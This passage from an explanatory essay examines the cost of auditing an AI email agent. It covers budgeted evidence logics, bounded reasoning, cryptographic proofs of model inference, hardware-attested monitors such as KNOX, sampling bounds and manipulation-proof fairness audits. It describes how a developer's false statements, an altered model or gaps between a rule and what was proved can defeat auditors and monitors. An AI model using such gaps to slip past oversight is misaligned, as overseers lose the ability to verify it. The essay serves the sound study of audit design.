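The second failure is familiar from any audit with a fixed number of hours, where an auditor may have time to check either half of the quarter's emails but not both. The fourth condition still gives an upper limit, since if a budget of *a* is enough for one claim and *b* for another, the two budgets combined are always enough for both. This failure cannot occur when prices are waiting times, because two waits of *a* days at the same time still take *a* days. The third failure occurs only when prices vary from state to state. In a uniform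 seat, a budget that can verify a claim can also verify that the claim is verifiable.

Majer and colleagues also prove that Int_a(P) is the overlap of For_a(P) with the ordinary interior of P. Awkwardly, this means an auditor can count as having truthful evidence when it has bought only a false statement. Suppose a developer states, for a price of 1, that Alice approved email 7. In fact Bob approved it, and the log would show this for a price of 5. The auditor buys only the developer's statement. That statement supports "Alice or Bob approved it", which is true, and by the second condition this weaker evidence also has a price of at most 1. The auditor therefore counts as having truthful evidence that somebody approved the email.

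Baltag and colleagues' definition avoids this, because a true argument must include a true piece of evidence that the agent already has. An auditor using the version with a stated verification effort would also need to require that the evidence obtained through that effort is true.

### One budget for support, another for objections

Density also needs a price. Evidence that would contradict a claim matters only if someone can afford to find it. Majer and colleagues call a set b-dense in state x if it has a state in common with every non-empty piece of evidence that b can buy in x. They then define belief and knowledge with two budgets, a for support and b for objections:

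- Bel^a_b(P) holds at x if a is enough in x to obtain some U ⊆ P that is b-dense in x.
- Kn^a_b(P) holds at x if, in addition, U contains x.

The objection budget may belong to an opponent, such as a rival expert, or to the same person who is seeking support. Majer and colleagues do not discuss audits, but a small example of one shows how the two budgets interact. In state c the developer complied. In state h it broke its rule, and only the gateway log shows this. The developer claims compliance in either state. The auditor requests the developer's statement and a copy of the log at the same time. The statement arrives after one day and the log after five, and the price of evidence is the number of days the auditor must wait.

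| Evidence | Days needed if the state is c | Days needed if the state is h |
|---|---|---|
| {c}: the firm complied | 1 | 1 |
| {h}: the firm broke the rule | Not available | 5 |
| {c, h}: nothing ruled out | 0 | 0 |
| ∅: a contradiction | Not available | 5 |

The last row follows from the fourth condition. At h, the statement and the log together rule out both states, and the auditor has both pieces of evidence after five days. The other four conditions hold too. The auditor never loses evidence by waiting longer, and weaker evidence never takes longer to get than stronger evidence.

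At h, the auditor can obtain {c} and {c, h} in one day. Both contain c, so {c} is 1-dense, and the auditor believes that the firm complied. This belief, Bel^1_1({c}), is false. Majer and colleagues call such belief superficial, since easily obtained support faces only easily obtained objections, and they compare it to unsubstantiated claims that spread on social networks. If the objection budget rises to 5, {h} becomes available from the log. It shares no state with {c}, so the belief fails. More support cannot restore the belief, because no other consistent evidence lies inside {c}.

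At h, the auditor has {h} after five days, and {h} is true, so h is in Int_5({h}). But Kn^5_1({h}) fails there, because the developer's false statement requires an objection budget of only 1 and supplies {c}, which contradicts {h}. A larger budget can only add objections, so the auditor does not know of the violation at any objection budget of 1 or more.

At c, the auditor can obtain {c} in one day, and {c} is true. Every consistent set that the auditor could obtain within five days also contains c. So Kn^1_5({c}) holds, which means that the auditor knows from one day of work that the firm complied, and no objection obtainable within five days would defeat that knowledge.

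A report that gave only the one-day figure would mislead its readers, because the work behind the finding took five days. After one day, an auditor at c and an auditor at h have the same statement. The auditor at c counts as knowing that the firm complied, but can find out that the statement survives objections only by waiting for the log or relying on someone who has seen it.

The objection budget should also be at least as large as the support budget. At h, an auditor with a support budget of 5 and an objection budget of 0 believes both that the firm complied and that it didn't, because the evidence for each claim goes unchallenged. If all the evidence the auditor can obtain as support also counts as a possible objection, two contradictory claims cannot both pass.

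### Whether a false statement should block knowledge

At h, one false statement by the firm can stop the auditor from ever knowing about the violation, however long the auditor spends on the log.

Suspending judgment is reasonable when the statement and the log contradict each other. Neither Baltag and colleagues nor Majer and colleagues rank sources by reliability, so their models give no reason to prefer one over the other, and the log might be the forgery. An auditor who reports a violation should also expect the firm to dispute it, and should have an answer ready.

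Baltag and colleagues accept that misleading evidence can destroy knowledge, even when that evidence is true. In the example of the email approved late, the auditor already has a grant without a time, {A, L}, and the manager's false assurance that approvals are never late, {A, N}. The auditor then learns from the gateway log that nobody had approved the email by the time it left, which is the true evidence {L, N}. Combined with the manager's assurance, this gives {N}, because if nobody approved the email beforehand and nobody ever approves late, then nobody approved it at all. {N} contradicts {A, L}, so {A, L} is no longer dense. The auditor no longer knows that a person approved the email, although the grant is still on file.

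The example has the same structure as one from the philosopher Peter Klein, which Baltag and colleagues analyse. Loretta fills in her tax return carefully and knows that she owes $500. She asks her accountant to check it. He finds no errors, but he accidentally leaves the word "no" out of his letter, which reads "Your return contains errors". If Loretta learned what the letter says, she would stop believing that she owes $500. She would have learned something true about what the letter says, but she would be misled by combining it with her trust that her accountant makes no mistakes in his letters.

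Klein responded that misleading evidence of this kind should not count against knowledge. Baltag and colleagues define new evidence as misleading if combining it with some existing piece of evidence produces a new piece of combined evidence that is false. They prove that an agent knows a claim, in their sense, exactly when it has an argument for the claim that no non-misleading evidence could defeat, so the agent can still lose that knowledge when it receives misleading evidence.

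Their distinction does not help the auditor at h. By their definition, evidence the agent already has is never misleading, even if false. The developer's statement arrives four days before the log, so the auditor already has it when the log comes, and it counts as an ordinary objection.

The auditor can avoid the problem by describing the statement differently. The auditor observes that the developer claims to have complied, which it does in both states. The statement then leaves both c and h open, and {c} is no longer available at h. After five days the auditor knows of the violation, whatever the objection budget. But knowing of compliance at c now takes five days instead of one, because the developer's word no longer supports it and an honest firm has to wait for the evidence from the log.

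Another solution is to limit objections by source. Suppose the resources are permissions instead of days: one to question the developer, another to read the log. Representing these permissions takes a semiring rather than a single number, because they differ in kind, not amount. If the objection budget is only permission to read the log, the developer's statement falls outside it, and the auditor knows of the violation at h.

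The first repair is better for testimony from the audited firm. The firm has an interest in the result, and an auditor who treats its claims as evidence of compliance gives it an easy way to block an adverse finding. When two independent records conflict, it seems right to suspend judgment until the auditor finds out which one is wrong.

### What the completeness theorems establish

Majer and colleagues build a formal language in which F_a φ means that a is enough to obtain evidence for φ, and □φ means that truthful evidence for φ exists at some price or none. Their axioms closely follow the conditions on the annotation. For example, the axiom F_a φ ∧ F_b ψ → F_ab (φ ∧ ψ) expresses the fourth condition, that if a is enough to obtain evidence for φ and b is enough to obtain evidence for ψ, then a and b together are enough to obtain evidence for φ ∧ ψ.

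They prove strong completeness for three classes of seats, each with its own axioms:

- all seats;
- seats that are strong and bounded, where trivial evidence is free, the strongest resource buys everything, and "a or b" is enough only if each of a and b is enough;
- seats that are strong, bounded and uniform.

Strong completeness means that a conclusion follows from a set of premises in every seat of the class exactly when the axioms derive it, even if the set is infinite. A law about prices that the axioms derive therefore holds whatever the prices are, and any proposed law they do not derive fails under some assignment of prices. The theorems do not provide a procedure for deciding which formulas are laws. It is an open problem whether such a procedure exists and how much computation it would need.

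The language also cannot express that a piece of evidence has a lowest price, even with the operator for "in every state" that Majer and colleagues add later. They use this operator to write formulas for belief and knowledge with two budgets, and prove these formulas correct for strong, bounded, uniform seats.

The audit of c and h is not uniform, since {h} is available in only one of the two states, and the formulas can give the wrong answer for non-uniform audits. The formula for belief requires that the objection budget not cover a truthful refutation in any state, but a budget of 5 covers one at h. Belief in compliance therefore fails everywhere under the formula, including at c, where the auditor has both belief and knowledge under the definitions. Anyone who applies the logic to an audit with prices like these has to use the definitions instead of the formulas.

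### Earlier logics of costly information

Naumov and Tao (2015), in *Budget-Constrained Knowledge in Multiagent Systems*, write □^c φ to mean that an agent could learn φ by spending at most c. Their example uses the fees that seven American states charged for a criminal background check. John has a record in Florida, where a check costs $24, and in Maryland, where it costs $18. For $18, an agent can learn that John has a record in at least one state. Learning that he has records in two states costs $42.

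Formally, each agent has a set of possible justifications, each with a price, and each justification leaves certain states indistinguishable. The agent can learn φ for c if some finite set of justifications costs at most c in total and leaves open only states in which φ is true. Three axioms govern the labels:

- Whatever an agent can learn is true.
- If the agent can learn φ for c, it can learn for c that it can do so.
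- If it can learn "φ implies ψ" for c and φ for d, it can learn ψ for c + d.

One standard law of knowledge fails, because an agent who cannot learn something may also be unable to learn that it cannot. Suppose Frank has no criminal record. An agent with $100 cannot learn that he has one, because he doesn't. To learn that it cannot, the agent would have to find out that no record exists, which requires checks in all seven states at a total cost of $144.

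Naumov and Tao show that this law can fail even if every check is free. Their example is the mathematician David Hilbert's imaginary hotel with infinitely many rooms. Even if the hotel is full, a guest cannot establish that it has no vacancy, because Naumov and Tao allow only finitely many checks before a conclusion. An auditor reading the endless stream of emails is in the same position.

All justifications in this system are truthful, so it cannot represent the developer's false statement. It is therefore simpler than a seat and closer to an audit in which only genuine records count. A later paper, *Information Flow under Budget Constraints* (Naumov and Tao, 2017), generalizes Armstrong's axioms from database theory, which describe how some pieces of information determine others, to a setting where information has a cost and the budget is limited.

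*Stratified Evidence Logics* (Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and colleagues, 2019) allows contradictory sources. It extends the evidence logic of van Benthem and colleagues by counting how many pieces of evidence, or how much effort, an agent needs to justify a claim. The resulting logic is complete and decidable. Majer and colleagues consider it perhaps the closest to their own, and show that its models are a special case of strong, bounded, uniform seats.

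The logics discussed so far treat a budget as a label, and agents never spend it. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents* (Dolgorukov, Galimullin and Gladyshev, 2024) models the spending. An agent pays to ask a reliable source whether a claim is true and receives a correct answer. The payment reduces the agent's budget, so it may not be able to afford a second question. Agents can also share the price of a question. Others see that someone asked but not what the answer was, and they can infer that the asker had enough to pay.

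Dolgorukov and colleagues require a question to cost the same as its negation in any given state, because answering "Was the email approved?" also answers "Was the email not approved?" Seats have no such rule. At h, evidence for compliance costs 1 and evidence for the violation costs 5, which is possible because one of the two sources is wrong. Dolgorukov and colleagues' logic is complete and decidable, and they give a polynomial-time algorithm for checking formulas in a finite model.

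Buying an answer also differs from buying evidence when the auditor does not know where to look, because the price covers the evidence but not the search for it. In Naumov and Tao's example, $18 is enough to learn that John has a record because a check in Maryland would find one, but an agent who starts with Hawaii spends $30 and finds nothing. The same is true of seats, since For_a requires only that some evidence within the budget exists. If 1 of the quarter's 10,000 emails lacks approval, matching one entry is enough to know that there is a violation, provided the auditor picks the right one.

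### Prices that nobody has measured

None of these papers measures what it takes to obtain evidence. The telescope budgets, the figures 42 and 43, and the five days for a log are all assumptions, and although Naumov and Tao use real fees, they apply them to a made-up investigation. A sceptic could say that a logic requiring such figures is no use to an auditor who doesn't know them.

The objection is fair for exact budgets, but many conclusions don't require exact figures. In the audit of c and h, any two waiting times in the same order as 1 and 5 would produce the same pattern. If the log arrived before the developer's statement, the pattern would reverse. The auditor would know of the violation at h as soon as the log arrived, then lose that knowledge when the statement came. An auditor who can rank its sources from quickest to slowest can therefore work out which beliefs are at risk, and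 from what.

Other results do not depend on the effort values assigned to the evidence. An objection budget smaller than the support budget can lead to contradictory beliefs, whatever units are used. Obtaining two findings together never takes more effort than the sum of the effort for each, so adding rough estimates for each gives a rough upper limit for both. If an auditor sets no limit on either budget, and every piece of evidence can be obtained with finite effort, the definitions reduce to those of topological evidence logic.

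An auditor should disclose both budgets, because "We found support for compliance" leaves out how hard anyone looked for evidence against it. For example, the auditor might write that the developer's records supported compliance and that nobody examined the gateway log. Readers can then see which objections remain untested, even if they don't know how much effort testing them would take.

In one of Majer and colleagues' examples, the cost of a piece of evidence is the probability of the states it rules out, a quantity that people do estimate. They describe it as the amount of risk someone is willing to tolerate. These costs add, so if one piece of evidence carries a 1 percent risk of excluding the truth and another carries a 2 percent risk, the two together carry a risk of at most 3 percent. For other resources, an auditor would have to find the costs by experiment, as Goyal and colleagues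 do when they vary data, compute and access.

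## The effort of reasoning and of checking a proof

An auditor may hold every relevant record and still not know whether the developer complied, because working out what the records imply takes effort. Suppose the developer hands over the weights of the email agent's model and claims that no prompt of exactly 50 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) makes the agent try to send an email without a grant. If the model always gives the same output for the same prompt, the weights determine whether the claim is true, and observing the system further would add nothing. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^250 such prompts, too many to run.

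The standard definition of knowledge ignores the effort of reasoning and of checking a proof, and counts the auditor as already knowing the answer. Majer and colleagues' budgets for evidence also leave this effort out, because an auditor whose budget covers a piece of evidence is counted as knowing everything that follows from it.

A milder form of the problem arises with ordinary logs. A rule such as "a valid invoice must eventually be paid" connects two events that may be months apart. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) tested how well language models judge whether a sequence of events follows such rules. Accuracy fell as the events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. Results were better when a language model only labelled the events and an algorithm applied the rules. Small models used this way matched or beat much larger models that judged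 the logs unaided.

### Logical omniscience

Logicians call the underlying problem logical omniscience. It comes from two assumptions that look harmless separately. The first is that an agent who knows A, and knows that A implies B, also knows B. The second is that an agent knows every theorem of its own logic. Applied repeatedly, these assumptions give the agent every consequence of what it knows, however long the derivation. Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, point out that such an agent could factor the product of two very large primes, because the product already contains all the information needed.

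One common remedy adds a filter to the standard definition. In algorithmic knowledge, which Joseph Halpern and Riccardo Pucella discuss in a 2011 paper on logical omniscience, an agent knows only what its algorithms can compute. An auditor whose only tool is a script that compares two logs would know only the mismatches that the script finds. Artemov and Kuznets object that filters tend to leave agents either too powerful or unable to draw simple conclusions. A limit on the algorithm's running time would help, but no sentence in the language of the logic could express it.

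Another remedy, from Ho Ngoc Duc's 2001 doctoral thesis, adds an operator for "after some effort". Agents then need not already know the consequences of their knowledge, but can come to know them. Artemov and Kuznets show that omniscience returns as soon as the effort operator is applied, because the operator does not measure how much effort the agent needs. Moss and Parikh's effort operator does not measure this either.

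### Justifications of feasible size

Artemov and Kuznets instead compare the length of a knowledge claim with the length of the proof behind it. Let A be the sentence "F is known", and let |A| be its length. They propose two tests for a logic:

- **Weak test:** there is a fixed polynomial P such that, whenever A is valid, F has a proof no longer than P(|A|).
- **Strong test:** an algorithm can construct a proof of F from A in polynomial time.

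The tests use the length of A because stating a theorem does not help anyone prove it. Fermat's Last Theorem was easy to state but went unproved for centuries. For the Four Colour Theorem, the proof assistant Coq produced a long formal expression from which a computer can rebuild and check the proof. A knowledge claim that includes such an expression is long, but it gives its reader enough to verify the theorem.

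Standard epistemic logics fail both tests, unless widely held conjectures in computer science are false. Putting K in front of F adds only one symbol, so a logic passes the weak test only if every valid F has a proof whose length is polynomial in the length of F. These logics include ordinary propositional logic, and if all its theorems had such short proofs, the complexity classes NP and co-NP would be equal. Passing the strong test would require P = NP.

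Artemov and Kuznets repair this by putting more information into the claim. They write K_n A for "A can be known in n steps" and count n towards the length of the sentence. If an agent can learn "A implies B" in n steps and A in m steps, it can learn B in m + n + 1 steps. The resulting logic passes the weak test when the length of a proof is the number of formulas in it. If the claim also records how the steps fit together and which axiom each one uses, the result is a form of justification logic, which passes the strong test.

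The statement "the firm complied" in an audit report corresponds to the bare K. A report that lists the grant covering each of the 10,000 emails is closer to justification logic, because a reader with the logs can repeat the check without searching for the matches.

The tests treat polynomial growth in effort as feasible, but a polynomial can still grow far too fast for a real auditor. They also cover only what a logic proves outright, not conclusions drawn from premises such as a log. Artemov and Kuznets leave reasoning from premises to future work. An auditor can partly avoid this restriction by including the log's contents in the theorem as a condition, as in "if the logs contain these entries, every email had a grant".

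### Reasoning by cases

Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, measure effort by how deeply an agent has to nest its reasoning by cases. They write B_k α to mean that an agent asked about α can confirm it with at most k effort. At level 0, the agent makes only simple inferences, such as concluding r from p and "not p, or r". At each higher level k, it may also choose a basic claim p and consider the cases where p is true and where p is false. It can confirm α at level k if it can confirm α at level k − 1 in both cases.

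Suppose an auditor has established three facts about a batch of emails:

- The day shift or the night shift approved the batch.
- If the day shift approved it, a signed-in person approved it.
- If the night shift approved it, a signed-in person approved it.

At level 1, but not at level 0, the auditor can conclude that a signed-in person approved the batch. If the day shift approved it, the conclusion follows from the second fact. If the day shift did not, the night shift did, and the conclusion follows from the third fact.

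An agent that can confirm a statement at one level can also confirm it at every higher level. If its information is finite, it can confirm each logical consequence at some level, so it approaches logical omniscience as the level rises. For a fixed level k, a program can answer queries in polynomial time if each fact is in a certain standard form. The work still grows quickly with k because each extra level can double the number of cases, so twenty nested splits can produce more than a million.

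An auditor could therefore report both what it read and the level at which it reasoned. If it reports "We found no contradiction between the records at level 2," there could still be a contradiction that appears only at level 3. Klassen and colleagues note that two logically equivalent sentences may belong to different levels, so a firm could make a compliance claim harder to confirm just by wording it awkwardly.

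The levels do not suit contradictory evidence, because an agent with inconsistent information can eventually derive any conclusion. An auditor whose sources disagree would have to resolve the conflict first.

### Layers of knowledge about knowledge

Some conclusions depend on what other people know. "Email 7 had a grant" has depth 0, "the regulator knows that email 7 had a grant" has depth 1, and each further layer of knowledge adds 1. Arthaud and Rinard (2023), in *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic*, give every agent a limit on the depth it can handle. Their language includes two kinds of depth atom: E_a^d means that agent a has depth exactly d, and P_a^d means that it has depth at least d. If d(φ) is the depth of φ, then:

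K_a φ holds exactly when φ is true in every state that a considers possible and a has depth at least d(φ).

Depth may vary from state to state, so agents can be uncertain about each other's limits and even about their own.

Arthaud and Rinard apply the logic to the muddy children puzzle. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone wants to wash. If k children are muddy and all the children reason perfectly, the muddy ones all realize they are muddy after k − 1 repetitions of the question.

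Suppose two children, Ann and Ben, are both muddy. Ann reasons that if she were clean, Ben would see no mud and would know at once that he was muddy. Ben did not know, so Ann concludes that she is muddy. This takes one layer of reasoning about someone else's knowledge. With three muddy children, Ann must consider what Ben would infer from what a third child knows, which takes two layers.

Arthaud and Rinard prove that a child can solve the puzzle with k muddy children only if it has depth at least k − 1 and knows that it does. These conditions are sufficient if the child also knows that a second muddy child knows its own depth is at least k − 2, that the second child knows that a third knows its own depth is at least k − 3, and so on. An announcement that an agent can follow reduces the agent's remaining depth by the depth of the announcement.

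An auditor needs no depth to match emails to grants, but needs at least one layer to take a regulator's silence as a sign that the regulator knows of no breach.

### When a classifier is opaque

Suppose the firm uses a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to decide which emails are external and so need approval. Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero (2023), in *A logical approach to algorithmic opacity*, use the evidence logic of van Benthem and colleagues to define when a classifier is opaque to a particular person. It is transparent to them if they meet three conditions, and opaque if they fail any one:

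- **Input:** they consider it possible that the item has the features that the classifier would correctly find in it.
- **Procedure:** for every possible item, they have evidence of how the classifier gets from its features to a verdict.
- **Output:** they do not disbelieve the verdict.

The example is a classifier that looks for dogs by the shape of the head, the shape of the nose and the length of the whiskers. Someone gives it a photo of a cat whose head matches the dog pattern. If this person is convinced that a cat's head could never match, the input condition fails. If they have evidence of how the classifier handles the cat but not of how it would handle a wolf, the procedure condition fails.

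The definition makes opacity relative to a person and a time, which fits an audit well. But in evidence logic, a piece of evidence supports everything it entails, so a complete copy of the classifier's code and weights would satisfy the procedure condition even for someone who doesn't know how the classifier classifies a wolf. The definition therefore covers opacity due to missing evidence, but not cases where someone has the evidence and hasn't worked out what follows from it. To cover both, it would need a limit on inference, such as Klassen and colleagues' levels.

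### Finding a proof and checking one

So far the auditor has done all the reasoning, but the developer can often do most of it instead. Factoring a large number may be infeasible, yet anyone who receives the factors can multiply them to check the answer. Similarly, the developer can find a proof and give it to the auditor, who then only has to check it.

How much this helps depends on the claim. One example is enough to prove that some 50-token prompt makes the agent break the rule, and the auditor can check it by running the model once. No general method produces a comparably short proof that no such prompt exists.

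A narrower claim is that a particular model produced a particular output. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that proves claims of this type, written y = F(W, x, r). Here y is the output, x the prompt, W the model's weights and r a random seed that the developer did not choose. In outline, such a proof works as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to W, a short string that acts as a fingerprint. The developer cannot later substitute other weights without changing the string.
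2. The developer runs the model, records the intermediate values and commits to this record too. If the run was correct, the values satisfy a very large set of equations.
3. A hash function turns the commitments into random-looking numbers, which the developer cannot choose freely. These numbers combine the equations into far fewer checks. If the record contains an error, at least one check almost certainly fails.
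4. The developer sends the answers to these checks. The auditor verifies them against the two commitments and accepts or rejects the proof.

A simpler example shows why random checks work. Suppose a developer claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns. Recomputing the product in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The auditor can instead choose a random vector v and check whether A(Bv) = Cv, which takes three million. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime of about two billion, an incorrect C passes with probability at most about one in two billion. Proofs of inference apply more elaborate checks to committed values, so the auditor does not need to see the matrices.

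*zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs of how a developer trained a language model, defines the properties that an auditor relies on. Completeness means an honest developer can produce a proof that the auditor accepts. Soundness means a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing. Zero knowledge means the auditor learns that the statement is true but nothing more about the weights or the intermediate values.

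An accepted proof therefore does not quite give the auditor knowledge in the strict sense, because it does not rule out every state in which the statement is false. For Sable, Solberg puts the soundness error at 2^−103 under standard cryptographic assumptions.

### What a proof costs

Solberg reports that earlier systems could prove an inference by a language model of up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes. Newer systems handle much larger models. The figures for zkLLM, an earlier system, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Those for FlashProve, developed by the AI company Anthropic, come from Solberg's comparison of it with Sable.

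| System | Model and number of parameters | Speed of proving | Size of proof | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion | 388 seconds per inference | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 111 tokens a second | 18.8 MB | Yes |

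The speeds are not directly comparable because the systems prove different statements under different conditions. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token of a reply, while a Sable proof covers every token and the rule for when the reply stops.

Proving takes much longer than running the model. Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites a proving time for FlashProve of 71 to 93 times what a standard eight-GPU server takes to process the prompt. Checking a proof is far quicker than producing it. It takes 2.36 seconds for zkLLM, and 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core for the three models that Solberg tested. *NanoZK* (2026) reports about 22 milliseconds to check separate proofs for the 12 layers of a model.

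Lighter protocols reduce the developer's work by checking only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol in which the developer commits to the whole computation but reveals only the values and weights along a path through the network. The auditor checks them in about 12 milliseconds.

If each of the quarter's 10,000 emails took 4,096 tokens, a developer using Sable would need almost 11 days on one GPU to prove them all. This would cost about $640, based on Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per email. The auditor would need about 53 hours on one processor core to check the proofs. This effort is manageable, but Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, and therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

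### Attestation by hardware

Hardware attestation takes much less effort from the developer. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that isolates code and data, even from the machine's operating system. The environment also signs a measurement of the code it has loaded. An auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the measurement with the expected value.

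*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) uses this hardware to supervise AI agents for regulators. For each task, the system generates a list of the applicable regulations, the expected tool calls and the permitted system calls. A monitor compares every action with the list and blocks any that do not match. It also keeps a signed record, which several regulators can check independently without seeing the weights. The attestations add less than 1 percent to the running time. For the email agent, such a monitor could block any email without a grant and give the auditor evidence that the monitor was running.

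This efficiency requires trust in the chip maker, and Song adds that attestation depends on the chip's firmware and on its resistance to attacks that infer secrets from its physical behaviour. Duddu and colleagues exclude attacks by someone with physical access to the machine, which is a serious limitation in a compliance audit because the audited firm may own the machine. A cryptographic proof avoids this problem because its soundness does not depend on who controls the hardware.

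Attestation can also certify a mistaken judgment. In KNOX, a language model decides whether an action complies with the regulations. The signed record shows that this model ran and what it decided, but not that the decision was correct.

### The gap between the rule and the statement proved

A proof covers only the formal statement that the developer proved. The 10,000 Sable proofs would show that the committed model wrote the emails, but not that anyone approved them, so every proof could be valid even if the firm broke its approval rule for all 10,000 emails.

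The statement proved may also describe a slightly different model from the one being served. Ordinary floating-point results can vary with the software and with how the server groups requests, so Solberg proves statements about an integer version of the model. On a standard test text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. A firm that serves the original model would therefore have proofs about a model its customers don't use. Song instead proposes proofs about the floating-point computation that ran, checked at random points. These proofs need no substitute model, but they allow errors and omissions up to a published threshold.

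Defenders of formal proofs can reply that the proofs make the gap explicit, so that someone can audit it. Solberg measures how far the integer model departs from the original and argues that anyone deploying the system must report the difference. Song lists the kinds of cheating the proof does not cover and labels each technical claim as, for example, proved, assumed, measured or open. An auditor can examine each of these items separately, which is hardly possible with a bare assurance that the right model ran.

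The same applies to the rule itself once someone writes it formally. Alamdari and colleagues use linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The rule for email 7 might become "email 7 is not sent until it has a grant". In this logic, "until" also requires that the grant eventually arrives. If the agent drafts the email but nobody approves it, so the agent never sends it, the firm has kept its rule but the formula is false. An auditor can find this mismatch by reading the formula, before anyone spends effort on a proof.

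The reply is convincing for gaps that someone has written down, although auditing them still takes effort and often requires other evidence, such as the grant log. It does not help with gaps that nobody has noticed, such as a second mail route that the formula omits.

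## Confidence from a sample of checks

One of Solberg's proofs of inference falls just short of knowledge in the strict sense, but its chance of error is so small that no regulator would reject it on those grounds. Most auditors accept a much higher chance of error. They seldom try to rule out every state in which a claim is false, and aim only to keep the chance of a wrong conclusion below a level chosen beforehand. More effort then gives a tighter bound on that chance. In what follows, "know" has its strict meaning again.

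Suppose a fraction p of the agent's emails lack a grant, and the auditor draws n emails at random. Each email drawn has a grant with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all n have one is (1 − p)^n. If all n have one, the auditor can exclude, at 95 percent confidence, every value of p for which that probability is 5 percent or less. For example, 0.99^300 is about 0.049, so an auditor who finds no violations in 300 emails can exclude a violation rate of 1 percent or more.

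After n clean draws, the auditor can exclude rates above roughly 3/n, because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn) for small p, and e^(−3) is about 0.05. To exclude a rate of one in a million, the auditor needs about 3 million clean draws. The auditor who found 500 clean emails earlier can exclude a rate above 0.6 percent, provided the 500 were a random sample.

The formula doesn't include the size of the record, so a clean sample of 300 emails excludes a 1 percent rate whether the record holds 10,000 emails or 10 billion.

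### "No violations" and "few violations"

The firm claimed that all 10,000 emails were approved, and how well a sample can test that claim depends heavily on the size of the record. If exactly one email was unapproved, a sample of 300 misses it 97 percent of the time.

| Unapproved emails among 10,000 | Chance that a random 300 includes none of them | Emails to read for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one |
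|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 74% | About 2,590 |
| 100 | 4.7% | 294 |
| 1,000 | Less than one in a trillion | 29 |

An auditor must read nearly the whole record to verify a rule that tolerates no violations, so the work grows with the record. If the rule tolerates violations in up to 1 percent of emails, about 300 checks are enough, however many emails the agent sends. A regulator who requires approval for every email but pays for only 300 checks is therefore auditing the 1 percent rule instead.

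A failure also has different consequences in the two audits. One unapproved email disproves the claim of "no violations" and ends the audit. Under the tolerant rule the firm may still be compliant, but the auditor needs a sample of 473 to rule out a 1 percent violation rate despite one failure. The auditor must choose between samples of 300 and 473 in advance. If the auditor reads 300 emails and extends the sample to 473 only after finding a failure, a firm with a 1 percent violation rate gets a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 4.9 to 7.5 percent.

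### Choosing the questions

So far the auditor has drawn emails blindly. An auditor who can question a model directly may do better by choosing each question based on earlier answers. The number of questions an audit needs is called its query complexity. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) began the study of query complexity for fairness audits. In that paper, the auditor wants to measure demographic parity, the difference between the rates at which a model gives two groups a favourable decision, to within an error ε. The auditor knows which family of models the company uses, but not which model in it.

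Measuring the difference between two groups to within ε by random sampling takes a number of queries proportional to 1/ε². By a standard bound, about 3,500 queries per group are enough to measure the difference to within 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, and about 88,000 per group are enough for 1 point. This takes many more queries than bounding a failure rate from a sample with no failures, where the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a sample of size n.

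An auditor who knows the model family can need far fewer queries. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income exceeds some threshold, and there are a million possible thresholds. The auditor can find the threshold in 20 queries by asking about the middle of the remaining range each time, and can then calculate the approval rate for any group whose incomes it knows. Yan and Zhang extend this idea to linear models with d features, assuming each group's features follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. They prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the auditor needs d or 1/ε² queries, whichever is smaller, and that no method can do substantially better.

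A company might also change its model after the audit. The new model must give the same answers to the auditor's questions but may differ everywhere else. An audit is manipulation-proof if its estimate is within ε of the true disparity for every model in the family that fits those answers. These models are the states consistent with the evidence, so a manipulation-proof audit gives the auditor knowledge, in the strict sense, of the disparity to within ε.

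One of Yan and Zhang's examples shows that a manipulation-proof audit can require far more queries than a confident estimate. The first group consists of a single profile that the company always refuses. The second has n equally common profiles, and the company may treat each one as it likes. A fixed number of random queries is enough to estimate the disparity to within 25 points with 90 percent confidence, however large n is. For a manipulation-proof audit, the number must grow in proportion to n, because if the auditor has asked about only half the profiles, the company can reverse its decisions on the other half.

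In the same example, an auditor who chooses profiles by a fixed procedure rather than at random also needs more than n/2 queries, even if the company never changes its model. If a model refuses everyone, the procedure produces a particular list of profiles. A second model that refuses exactly those profiles and accepts the rest would give identical answers.

For fixed procedures, Yan and Zhang define the smallest number of queries that is always enough. Let V be the set of models that fit the answers so far. Cost(V) is 0 if the disparities of the models in V differ by at most 2ε, since their midpoint is then close enough to all of them. Otherwise:

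Cost(V) = 1 + min over questions x of max over answers y of Cost(V after answer y to x).

The formula assumes the worst answer to each question, and the auditor picks the question whose worst answer is least bad. Under standard assumptions, computing the formula's value is intractable even approximately, so the paper also gives a faster randomized algorithm that needs somewhat more queries.

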